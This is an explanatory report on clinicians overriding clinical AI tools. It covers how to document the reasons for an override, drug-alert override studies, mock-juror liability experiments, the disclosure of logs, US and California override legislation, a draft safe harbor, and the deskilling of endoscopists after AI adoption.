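No study appears to have compared the alternatives, but the invented department with 1,000 head scans gives a rough idea of the work involved. Its radiologists disagreed with the software 160 times, keeping their own answer in 100 cases and switching in 60. Suppose that each reason takes a minute to write and that 150 of the patients take blood thinners.

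| When a reason is required | Entries | Writing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 100 | 1.7 hours | Agreeing avoids the work |
| Every scan | 1,000 | 16.7 hours | Entries soon become routine |
| A random tenth of scans | 100 | 1.7 hours | About 90 of the 100 overrides have no reason |
| Patients on blood thinners | 150 | 2.5 hours | No reasons for other patients |
| Every initial disagreement, even if she switches | 160 | 2.7 hours | Needs a locked first read |

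Requiring a reason for every scan treats agreeing and disagreeing with the AI equally, but most entries would probably say "agree with AI". HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint arguing that human oversight of AI often collapses into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals", partly because of time pressure. A compulsory box would not change that. A department that wants reasons for agreement should ask radiologists to describe the finding in their own words, such as "thin band, new since last year".

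Recording reasons for only a random sample of scans takes little effort and is useful for monitoring. The system should choose the scans after the radiologist has given her final answer, so that she can't change the answer to avoid the form. But a sample gives a radiologist little legal protection, because an override that leads to a lawsuit will probably not be in it.

A risk threshold requires written reasons only in cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The threshold should depend on the risk to the patient rather than on the software's score. Otherwise, nobody has to give a reason when the software misses a bleed and gives the scan a low score, even though the radiologist may have relied on that score.

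The last option is the best for a department that already uses locked first reads. Once a radiologist has recorded an answer that conflicts with the software's, she has to give a reason whether she keeps her answer or switches, so switching saves no work. A department without locked first reads could require reasons in cases involving high-risk patients and in a small random sample of the rest.

### What happened to reason fields on drug alerts

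Prescribing software has long warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations and asked those who override a warning to give a reason, usually from a menu. The reasons they give are often useless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) notes that many studies have found that doctors override alerts frequently.

In 2013, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. Prescribers chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times. The researchers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate.

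Doctors at a tertiary hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, published in 2023. The three most common reasons, in the same order as in the 2013 study, were that the doctor would monitor the patient, that the doctor would adjust the dose, and that the patient had already tolerated the combination. These accounted for 86% of overrides, up from 77% in the earlier study. Doctors typed their own reason in 0.6% of cases and gave none in 13%. Any of the three may be a good reason, but selecting "will monitor" from a menu does not show that anyone monitored the patient.

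In 2022, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* analysed about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where the records were even worse. For 37.7% of the overrides, nobody selected a reason. For another 43.3%, the reason was "physician approved override", which only restates that the alert was overridden. Staff typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so only about one override in a thousand had an intelligible typed explanation.

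None of these studies follows a hospital from the day it introduced its menu, so they can't show how quickly the reasons deteriorated. A useless reason can also accompany a good decision, and the 2013 researchers raised no objection to about two-thirds of the overrides they examined. Drug alerts probably interrupt doctors far more often than flags on head scans would. Even so, the Saudi figures are a strong warning against including "clinical judgment" as a menu option on an AI override form.

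A better form would appear less often, start blank and ask for something specific, such as the date of the earlier scan. Someone also has to read the entries. A department could remove the names from ten entries each month and ask a colleague to match them to the ten scans. If the colleague can't match them, the entries are too generic.

Override rates are hard to interpret without reading the reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically, or just that the model is accurate or the cases are easy. A high rate may mean vigilance or alert fatigue. If a hospital set its staff a target rate, it would only give them another reason to enter something they didn't believe.

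### How lay people judge disagreement with AI

In the United States, a jury may eventually have to assess a professional's recorded reason for overriding AI. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might react to a radiologist who disagreed with AI in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. The participants, 1,334 American adults, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that the participants answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

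When the AI had flagged the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% held her liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too and 56.3% when no AI was involved. The difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could easily be due to chance. The radiologist therefore looked worse when the AI disagreed with her, but got no clear protection when it agreed. For lung cancer, 78.7% held her liable when the AI had flagged it, compared with about 64% or 65% when the AI had missed it or no AI was involved. The same team later found that jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

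Some participants also learned the AI's error rates. When they heard that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared were abnormal (its false omission rate), the share who blamed the radiologist for a brain bleed that the AI had also missed fell from 50.0% to 34.0%. Cheng and Shroff report that participants who heard that half of the AI's flags were false (its false discovery rate) were also less likely to side with the patient.

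Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think AI is "magic" until they hear that it makes mistakes. This fits the case where half the AI's flags were wrong. It fits the 1% figure less well, since that figure makes the AI sound extremely reliable. Jurors may have thought that if such a good system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. They could have been too impressed by the number, because if 1% of all scans show a bleed, software that never flags anything has a false omission rate of 1%.

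The false discovery rate is the more useful figure for an override, so the good sample entry includes local data on flags of the same kind. An opposing expert could still challenge the figures at a real trial.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had earlier examined a treatment decision. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as high. Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and she was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

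*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment in 2023 with American adults and in 2023 and 2024 with German physicians. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
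| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose, against AI advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, against AI advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Doctors were rated lowest when they rejected AI advice that matched standard care. These doctors also gave an unusual treatment, so their rating reflects both rejecting the AI's advice and departing from standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, ratings were 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

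By 2023, the AI's support raised American participants' ratings by only 0.42 points. The pattern was the same, but the penalty for disagreeing with the AI had fallen by about two-thirds. Attitudes to AI may have changed, though the question participants were asked also differed slightly. The German result matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they also gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. The sample was only 248 doctors from four academic hospitals.

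The public may also care how much the doctor contributed, a question Choi, Kim and colleagues examined in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that people held a hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when a harmful event involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor.

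A companion study compared three situations, in which the doctor had only a limited oversight role, reviewed or built on the AI's output, or actively combined that output with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the third situation and said they were less likely to complain. The study measured blame for hospitals, so it is weaker evidence about individual doctors. Participants also accepted the description of the doctor's role, whereas a patient's lawyer would look for evidence that the doctor had really made an independent assessment.

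None of these experiments varied whether the doctor had written down a reason. They suggest that a written reason could help by giving jurors the error rate and evidence of real involvement, but nobody has tested an actual override note.

### When a written reason helps or hurts a defence

A radiologist's reason helps most when it is specific to the patient and recorded at the time, before anyone knew the outcome. English judges tend to trust documents written at the time more than memories. In Gestmin v Credit Suisse (2013), a commercial case, Mr Justice Leggatt explained that litigation can distort what witnesses remember. A radiologist may sincerely testify three years later that she compared the band with an earlier scan, but an entry from that night is better evidence.

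Her expert can also use the entry to address the third question from *Penney*, whether a competent radiologist could have seen the band and reported no bleed. It records which features she relied on and how she weighed a missed bleed against the danger of stopping the blood thinner. She can also use it to answer some of the challenges that NHS Resolution expects in AI claims, including whether the clinician applied her own judgment and whether she disregarded a known limitation of the tool.

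The note weakens her defence if it shows that she recognised a serious risk and did nothing. Suppose she wrote, "Could be a thin bleed, but these flags are usually false. No action." She could not then claim to have confidently identified thickened membrane. The patient's lawyer would ask why she didn't arrange a repeat scan, and she would have no good answer. In some American states, evidence that a doctor consciously disregarded a serious danger could also support a claim for punitive damages, although such awards are rare in malpractice cases.

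Leaving the doubt out of the note would not protect her, because the AI's flag is still on file and, without an explanation, the court may infer that she had no reason to override it. If a doubt is worth recording, she should usually act on it or explain why acting would be more dangerous.

A formulaic reason may be nearly as bad as no reason. If a clinician has entered "clinical judgment" for 300 other overrides, it is poor evidence that she thought about this one. Rewriting the entry after the patient has deteriorated is worse, because the edit history may expose the change and damage her credibility on everything else. She can add an explanation later if she marks it with the date she wrote it.

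Recorded reasons for agreeing with AI can also be useful in court, where a clinician accused of blindly following wrong advice can point to the features that made it look right. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 health professionals, of whom three worried about the legal consequences of not following AI and two thought AI tools could improve the record of why they had chosen a treatment. Unless a statute provides otherwise, such a record is only evidence, and the court can still find the reasoning careless.

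### Whether the patient can obtain the logs

Clinicians should assume that a patient who sues can obtain both the override note and the relevant software logs. In England, data protection law lets patients request their personal data, which would normally include a note about their scan. If they sue, court rules generally require each side to disclose relevant documents, including those that harm its own case. The rules define a document as anything in which information is recorded, so they cover electronic logs. If certain conditions are met, a court can also order disclosure before a claim starts or from a non-party, such as the software company.

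Many hospitals may find it harder than they expect to keep internal audits private. In Waugh v British Railways Board (1980), the House of Lords ordered disclosure of an internal accident report because preparing for litigation had not been its dominant purpose. A hospital would probably also have to disclose a routine audit that found the software right in 15 of 50 disagreements, if the audit was relevant to the case.

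In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can obtain relevant electronic records through discovery unless the records are privileged or the request is disproportionate. In Vargas v. Lee (2019), a New York appeals court allowed a malpractice plaintiff to obtain the audit trail of a patient's electronic records. A department's audit of its software may stay confidential in states that protect quality reviews.

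The logs can confirm or discredit a written reason. They may show when the radiologist opened the scan, when the AI's result appeared and whether she later edited her note. If she wrote that the band matched last year's scan, but the logs show that she never opened that scan, the note would leave her worse off than if she had written nothing.

If a hospital keeps AI logs for only the legal minimum, they may be gone long before a patient sues. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the duties for most AI medical devices will apply from August 2028. An English patient usually has three years to sue, from the injury or from when they learned of it.

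Clyde & Co advise defendants to preserve audit trails along with evidence about training, validation and the tool's known limitations. If the software company holds the logs, the hospital needs a contract that lets it retrieve them and identify which version of the tool it was using. Otherwise, it may be unable to prove, for example, that its radiologist opened last year's scan.

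## Laws that protect professionals who override AI

A written reason for an override is evidence, but it gives no legal protection by itself. The radiologist's manager may be able to read the same logs as the patient's lawyer, and either could use them against her. Legislators have therefore considered statutes to protect professionals who override AI.

People often use "right to override" for laws with very different effects. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would stop a hospital from punishing a radiologist for overriding AI but would still let the patient sue her. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that on 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, both bills about clinicians' judgment.

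| Legal tool | Whom it restrains | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | The employer | Right to Override Act (S. 2997) | Introduced in October 2025 and sent to a Senate committee |
| Duty to preserve judgment | The hospital or practice | California's AB 1979 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Malpractice shield | The patient who sues | Maine's guideline programme | Ran from 1992 to 1999; covered guidelines, not AI |
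| Bar on blaming the professional for not overriding | A hospital or vendor defending a claim | California's AB 2575 | Vetoed |
| Vendor liability | The company that makes the tool | EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |

### Protection from the employer

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Right to Override Act on 9 October 2025. It would require hospitals, clinics and health insurers that use clinical AI to let professionals override it promptly whenever they judge it appropriate for the patient. An employer could not respond by dismissing the professional, giving them a worse schedule or marking them down in a performance review. The bill also covers doctors who are not employees but have admitting privileges, which let them treat patients at a hospital. The hospital could not revoke those privileges because of an override.

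The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeat. The professional could also sue for her losses, and a court could award her an additional $5,000 to $20,000. For complaints to the department, the bill uses the rules of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under those rules, a worker has to show that the protected act contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without that act.

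The protection depends on what the professional herself thought was appropriate, and the bill does not require her view to be reasonable. If a hospital disciplined a radiologist who carelessly rejected correct AI flags every week, it would have to show that it did so for her carelessness and not for overriding the AI. That could be difficult when the overrides are the main evidence of carelessness.

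The most unusual part of the bill is its rules on override data, which is any data about whether professionals followed or departed from AI outputs, including metadata and audit data. A hospital's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough that someone could identify its members. The prohibition has exceptions for telling a patient about a decision in their care and for legal proceedings, including malpractice claims. A lawyer suing a radiologist could therefore learn that the radiologist rejects 40% of the software's flags, even if the head of radiology never does.

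The prohibition has a sensible purpose, because managers could easily push staff into agreeing with the software by ranking them on override rates. But a department needs individual figures to find a radiologist who keeps abandoning correct answers. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether an analyst could send a doctor her own results. Hospitals could still review how well the AI performs, often using only department-wide figures, but where only three radiologists work nights, even an average might reveal too much. It would be better to let each professional see her own data, and to let a clinical reviewer who has no say over her pay or shifts see it for training.

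The bill states that it does not protect a professional from a negligence claim over care she provided by overriding AI.

England has no equivalent law. Whistleblowing legislation protects workers who report dangers to health and safety, so it could cover a radiologist who reports that the software keeps missing bleeds. Rejecting one of the software's flags is not a report, so she would probably have to rely on ordinary employment law if the hospital punished her for it.

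### California's duty to preserve judgment

AB 1979 applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Its sponsor, the California Nurses Association, began with a much stronger text than the one the governor signed.

| Version of AB 1979 | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2026 | Do not use AI for tasks that replace a professional's judgment |
| 23 April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when approving decisions based on it |
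| 2 July 2026 | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment |
| As signed | The July duty, with scheduling and payment tools excluded |

The April wording comes from the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). According to a later analysis by the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, the first version did not define professional judgment, and critics complained that the bill was too rigid and did not separate AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. The Medical Board of California lists the California Radiological Society, which wanted amendments, among the opponents. The California Hospital Association had also opposed the bill, but its *Bill Tracker* now lists the association as neutral.

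The July amendment replaced a duty to ensure that professionals exercise judgment with a duty to preserve their ability to do so. A radiologist who accepts forty outputs in a row without looking at a scan still has that ability. Holland & Knight describe the signed law as requiring clinicians to exercise judgment. But Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a section-by-section briefing on the final text, and the hospital association both describe a duty to preserve the ability, which matches the July wording.

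The bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, cited an experiment in which support from a biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. Those clinicians were already free to disagree with the model, so a law that guarantees this freedom does little about the problem she described.

AB 1979 also doesn't address batch approvals. Suppose a hospital's software labels thirty chest X-rays normal and lets a radiologist sign all thirty reports with one click. A regulator could have objected under the 23 April wording that these decisions rested solely on the AI, but under the signed law the hospital can reply that the radiologist was free to open any of the X-rays.

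A regulator could still argue that a hospital hasn't taken reasonable steps if its workload leaves no time to open the images. The regulator could also rely on a separate part of the law, which prohibits using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. If nobody looks at the X-rays, the software has arguably reported on them by itself. Nobody has tested either argument, and guidance from the licensing boards would help hospitals more than waiting for a case.

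The weaker duty has some advantages. A strict ban on decisions based solely on AI could have stopped a programme that safely adjusts insulin doses, even if a doctor's approval only added delay. It would also have been hard to prove whether a doctor had exercised judgment or only clicked a box. The final wording seems reasonable for low-risk tasks, but it is too weak for a head scan.

Regulators enforce the law. A doctor who runs her own office has the duty to preserve professional judgment there, so the Medical Board could discipline her under the law even though it is meant to protect professionals. The law also does not protect her from a negligence claim. If a hospital violates the law, a patient's lawyer might cite the violation as evidence against the hospital.

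### The bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 2575 combined protection from retaliation with a limit on what hospitals and AI companies could argue in court. The union National Nurses United supported it as a way to let staff override unsafe AI outputs without fear of retaliation and to stop developers and hospitals from easily escaping responsibility. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pressed him to sign and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

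The employment part originally prohibited retaliation against workers who overrode a tool or complied with it. At a meeting in April, a committee of the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences heard the objection that this might shift all professional accountability from employees to the employer. Legislators then narrowed the text so that an employer could not retaliate "based solely on" an override or on reliance, and the worker still had to meet the standard of care.

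Holland & Knight reports that Newsom gave two reasons for the veto: the "solely based on" standard was impractical, and the state labor commissioner, who would have heard the complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

Both criticisms seem fair. A hospital that wants to punish a radiologist for overriding AI can usually find a second reason, such as a few late reports, and the word "solely" would then defeat her complaint. The federal bill avoids this problem because the override need only have contributed to the decision to punish her. A new California bill could also have the commissioner ask a panel of doctors whether an override was clinically defensible. The federal bill would need something similar, since Labor Department investigators are no better qualified than the commissioner to read a CT scan. Newsom praised the aims of AB 2575 and urged legislators to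 try again.

The bill would also have required employers to tell staff when they could override AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) shows how the wording of this notice changed. The original notice would have told workers that they could override whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient. The amended notice, which also appears in a version of the California Legislature's *CA AB2575*, is much narrower and covers overrides that the worker judges necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. If a surgeon could meet the standard of care by either operating or waiting, neither choice is necessary, so the notice would not clearly tell her that she could reject the software's recommendation.

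The other half of the bill concerned superseding cause, which in American law is a later event that a court treats as ending the legal responsibility of whoever made the earlier mistake. A hospital or vendor whose tool's advice was wrong might argue that the radiologist's failure to override it was a superseding cause. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool from making that argument.

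Suppose a man suffers a stroke because the software wrongly flagged a bleed and the radiologist followed it. A jury values his injury at $2 million and finds the vendor 40% responsible, the hospital 30% and the radiologist 30%. If the vendor proves a superseding cause, it pays nothing. AB 2575 would have barred that defence, but the vendor could still have argued that the radiologist deserved 80% of the blame, because the bill allowed evidence about comparative fault. The bill also left other defences available. For instance, makers of drugs and medical devices can often defend themselves by showing that they adequately warned the doctor.

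The bar might not have changed many verdicts, because courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and a busy doctor following a flag is very foreseeable. But the bar would have removed a bargaining point from settlement talks. Newsom's two reasons, as Holland & Knight reports them, apply only to the employment half, so legislators could bring the bar back as a separate bill.

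A related California rule already prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A hospital in the state can still try to blame the doctor who failed to stop the system.

Another bill Newsom signed, SB 947, gives professionals some indirect protection from their employers. From July 2027, an employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a human has to support the decision with other evidence. That should help a radiologist whose hospital uses software to rank staff by override rate, at least if the ranking is the hospital's only evidence.

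### Making the vendor liable

Vendor liability would give the patient someone else to claim against. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient will not have to prove that the company was careless. The patient will still have to prove that the product was defective, but a court can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also stops a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the patient because someone else contributed to the harm, although the manufacturer may still recover part of the money from that person. This rule goes further than the similar bar in AB 2575.

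Medical Protection wants a similar change in the UK. The AMA has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures. It also argues that whoever orders doctors to use a tool should bear the liability if that order prevents them from reducing the risk.

Bills in Congress take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI products. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional used their tool, if the developers had published specified information about it. That could make the professional the obvious person to sue.

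Even strong vendor liability would not make a company pay for every wrong output. A court may decide that software that misses one in twenty bleeds is as safe as people are entitled to expect. If a radiologist rejects a correct flag, the output was not defective.

### How to draft a safe harbor

A safe harbor shields conduct from liability, wholly or in part, if the person met stated conditions. For AI overrides, a draft might read:

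> A court must presume that a licensed professional acted with reasonable care in departing from a clinical AI tool's output if, before anyone knew the outcome, she:
>
> 1. examined the case herself;
> 2. recorded a reason specific to the patient that another professional could check; and
> 3. told the clinician responsible for the patient that she disagreed with the tool, and recommended a next step.
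>
> The claimant may rebut this presumption by clear and convincing evidence. It does not apply to reckless conduct, to a false or altered record, or to a failure to tell the patient about reasonable alternatives. It does not limit the liability of her employer.

The draft covers any licensed professional acting within the scope of her licence. Also requiring a locked first read would exclude most clinicians, because their hospitals don't offer one. A locked read could still help a professional prove that she met the first condition.

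The conditions should be facts that a court can check quickly. If the safe harbor's third condition required "reasonable follow-up", experts would still argue about what was reasonable. A court can easily check whether a report mentioned the disagreement and recommended a repeat scan. This condition would also have helped the 70-year-old man, because his ward would have known that the software had flagged a bleed. However, some wards would order extra tests whenever a report mentioned a disagreement.

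Immunity, the strongest protection a statute can give, ends the claim against a professional who meets the conditions, however bad her reason for the override. A presumption of reasonable care still lets the patient try to prove that the professional was careless. An ordinary presumption would do very little, because a patient already has to prove carelessness on the balance of probabilities. The draft therefore requires clear and convincing evidence, an American standard that demands considerably more certainty. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the override was careless, the patient would normally win on that point but would lose under the draft.

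English civil courts do not use that standard. Under an English version, a court might ask whether any responsible professional could have relied on the recorded reason. This would add almost nothing to the Bolam–Bolitho test for a choice of treatment, but it could help more with diagnosis, where the *Penney* questions apply.

A more modest statute could leave the standard of proof unchanged and provide that an AI output is not, by itself, evidence that the professional was careless. Experts could still explain how the professional should have responded to it. The judge would tell jurors not to treat disagreement with the software as negligence in itself. This instruction is meant to counter the extra blame that mock jurors placed on a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI flag. Nobody appears to have tested whether such an instruction works.

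### What guideline safe harbors achieved

American states have tried safe harbours for doctors who follow clinical guidelines. In Maine's programme, which began in 1992, specialist groups wrote guidelines for anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. Doctors who had joined could defend a malpractice claim by proving they had followed the relevant guideline. Patients could not use that guideline to show negligence unless the doctor raised it first.

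Most eligible doctors had good reason to join, since the guidelines could help but not hurt them. Yet doctors hardly ever used the defence in court, and state officials later found no measurable effect on claims or insurance premiums.

In 2014, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims to examine what a similar law might have done in Oregon. They judged that a safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of the claims. They thought the larger benefit might be safer care, if the law encouraged doctors to follow the guidelines.

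A safe harbor changes the result of a malpractice claim only when a doctor meets its conditions and would otherwise have lost. This is uncommon, because a doctor who can prove that she followed a respected guideline usually has a good defence already. The same would probably be true of professionals who override AI. For example, if professionals rejected AI advice in 50 of 1,000 malpractice claims, met the safe harbor's conditions in 20 of those, and would have won 15 of the 20 anyway, the safe harbor could change at most five results, or 0.5% of all claims.

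The comparison with Maine is imperfect because its doctors could point to a rule their specialty had written in advance, whereas a professional who overrides AI has to defend a judgment about one patient. That makes her case less predictable, so she may need protection more than a doctor who followed a guideline. It also makes the protection harder for a court to apply.

A safe harbor for doctors who follow approved guidelines might increase the pressure to agree with AI. If software recommends treatment according to an approved guideline, only a doctor who accepts the recommendation gains the protection. A state that adopts such a safe harbor should therefore give equal protection to doctors who document a reason for treating a particular patient differently.

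A safe harbor might still reassure doctors, even if it rarely decided a case. The chest X-ray experiment suggests the effect would be modest, since deleting the AI result changed radiologists' decisions only slightly. No statute can help a radiologist who misses a cancer because the software marked nothing. Fear of liability plays no part in that error, because she never decides to disagree with the software.

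### Careless overrides and uncompensated patients

A safe harbor for overrides could also protect bad ones, which may be the majority when the software is more accurate than the professional. The conditions exclude overrides with no reason or with a reason nobody can check, but they still cover a radiologist who glances at last year's scan for two seconds and writes a fluent, specific and wrong comparison. System logs might show how briefly she viewed the scan, and the patient could use them to rebut the presumption, though some careless overrides would still be protected.

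Lawmakers can reduce that risk by limiting the protection to tasks where good evidence shows that professionals correct enough of the AI's errors to justify it. Reading head scans might qualify, but routine insulin adjustment probably would not. The list would need regular review, because a software update could change which tasks qualify.

The other objection is that a safe harbor that changes verdicts will sometimes deny injured patients compensation that a court would otherwise have awarded. Their costs, such as lifetime care for brain damage, don't depend on whether the radiologist wrote a good note.

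The draft tries to solve this by leaving the employer liable, but that is not enough. An employer usually has to pay for harm caused by an employee only if the employee was negligent. If the court presumes that the radiologist took reasonable care, the claim against the hospital may fail along with the claim against her. A better draft would let the court decide negligence in the ordinary way and protect her only from having to pay. Doctors employed by the US government already have this protection, because their patients have to sue the government instead of them.

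This would change little for NHS doctors, because the trust normally pays already. They may worry more about their reputation or a complaint to the General Medical Council, which can restrict their licence. The change would matter more to American doctors who are not hospital employees, but the statute would then have to name another payer, such as the hospital that chose the software or a fund paid for by insurers.

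Protecting professionals from having to pay damages themselves seems better than making the patient's case harder to prove, but it could increase pressure from employers. If a hospital alone pays for wrong overrides, it has a financial reason to discourage its radiologists from overriding the AI. A law of this kind therefore also needs to protect professionals from retaliation.

### One override under all five laws

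Suppose the radiologist who rejected a correct flag works in California in late 2027. She writes "no bleed" in her report and does not mention the software's finding. The injured man sues her, the hospital and the vendor. Meanwhile, the hospital takes away her better-paid night shifts because software ranks her as the radiologist who overrides most often.

If Congress had passed the Right to Override Act, her loss of shifts would count as an adverse employment action. The hospital would then have to show convincingly that it would have removed her anyway, for example because colleagues had reviewed a sample of her scans and found that she had read them poorly. Because AB 2575 was vetoed, she would have to rely on SB 947, which could help if the ranking had led to discipline and the hospital had no other evidence.

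AB 1979 does not help her much, because she was able to disagree with the software and did. If the hospital had given her thirty seconds per scan, it might have failed to take reasonable steps, and a regulator could act. Such a short limit might also support the man's claim against the hospital, but it would not excuse an unqualified report.

The draft safe harbor would not protect her either, because she gave no reason and did not tell the ward about the disagreement. Suppose she had compared the band with last year's scan, reported the disagreement and recommended a repeat scan in 12 hours. The bleed grows after eight hours, and the experts disagree about whether 12 was too long. If the judge or jury thinks it 60% likely that the interval was careless, she loses on breach under ordinary law, but the safe harbor protects her.

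The bar on the superseding-cause defence has no effect here, because the software was right and nobody claims she should have overridden it. Vendor liability fails for the same reason. Her lawyers might argue that she had learned to distrust the product because of its many false alarms along the tentorium, but they would have to show that the false-alarm rate made it defective and explain why she sent a high-risk patient home without a repeat scan.

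The results change in the other version of the case, where she followed a wrong flag and the man had a stroke.

| Legal tool | She rejects a correct flag | She follows a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Protects her job, under the federal bill | The federal bill covers only overrides; AB 2575 covered reliance too |
| Duty to preserve judgment | Little help, since she did disagree | May count against a hospital that left her no time to check |
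| Malpractice shield for overrides | Helps only if she met the conditions | Does not apply |
| Bar on the superseding-cause defence | Does not apply | Stops the hospital and vendor from escaping all liability this way |
| Vendor liability | Unlikely, because the output was right | Possible, if the product was defective |

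## Scheduled practice without AI

In scheduled practice without AI, professionals do some of their work, or some test cases, with the software switched off. This aims to maintain their skills, because a law that protects independent judgment doesn't help a professional who has lost the ability to exercise it.

Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video. An endoscopist's skill is usually measured by her adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies without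 AI after four Polish centres introduced the software.

### Four ways to practise

Fixed AI-off sessions are the most popular proposal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published reply with the same title as the Polish study, want hospitals to schedule routine work or simulation with the software disabled, and to audit performance separately with and without AI. In a letter printed beside theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose periodic AI-off sessions for trainees. A commentary by Omer Ahmad of University College London recommended regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique made a similar suggestion in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues don't say how many sessions a doctor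 would need, and nobody yet has the data to work that out.

Random withholding means turning AI off on randomly chosen days or in randomly chosen rooms, so doctors can't save their difficult patients for the days when it is on. The Polish centres switched the software on and off by date, and a Japanese hospital installed it in half its rooms. Both did so for research rather than to preserve skills.

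Professionals can also practise on test sets, which put no patient at risk. The NHS breast screening programme already has such a scheme, PERFORMS, in which readers assess difficult mammograms with known outcomes.

The strictest form of scheduled practice would require a minimum number of cases completed without AI for certification. Certification rules often set a minimum for total cases. For example, American doctors who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 every two years, but the federal rule sets no minimum for reading without AI. No certifying body appears to have adopted such a minimum.

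### The fall in detection in Poland

The Polish study was part of a larger trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Budzyń and colleagues compared roughly three months before the software was introduced with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place. They counted only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 before and 648 after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

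The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. With the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than without it a few months earlier.

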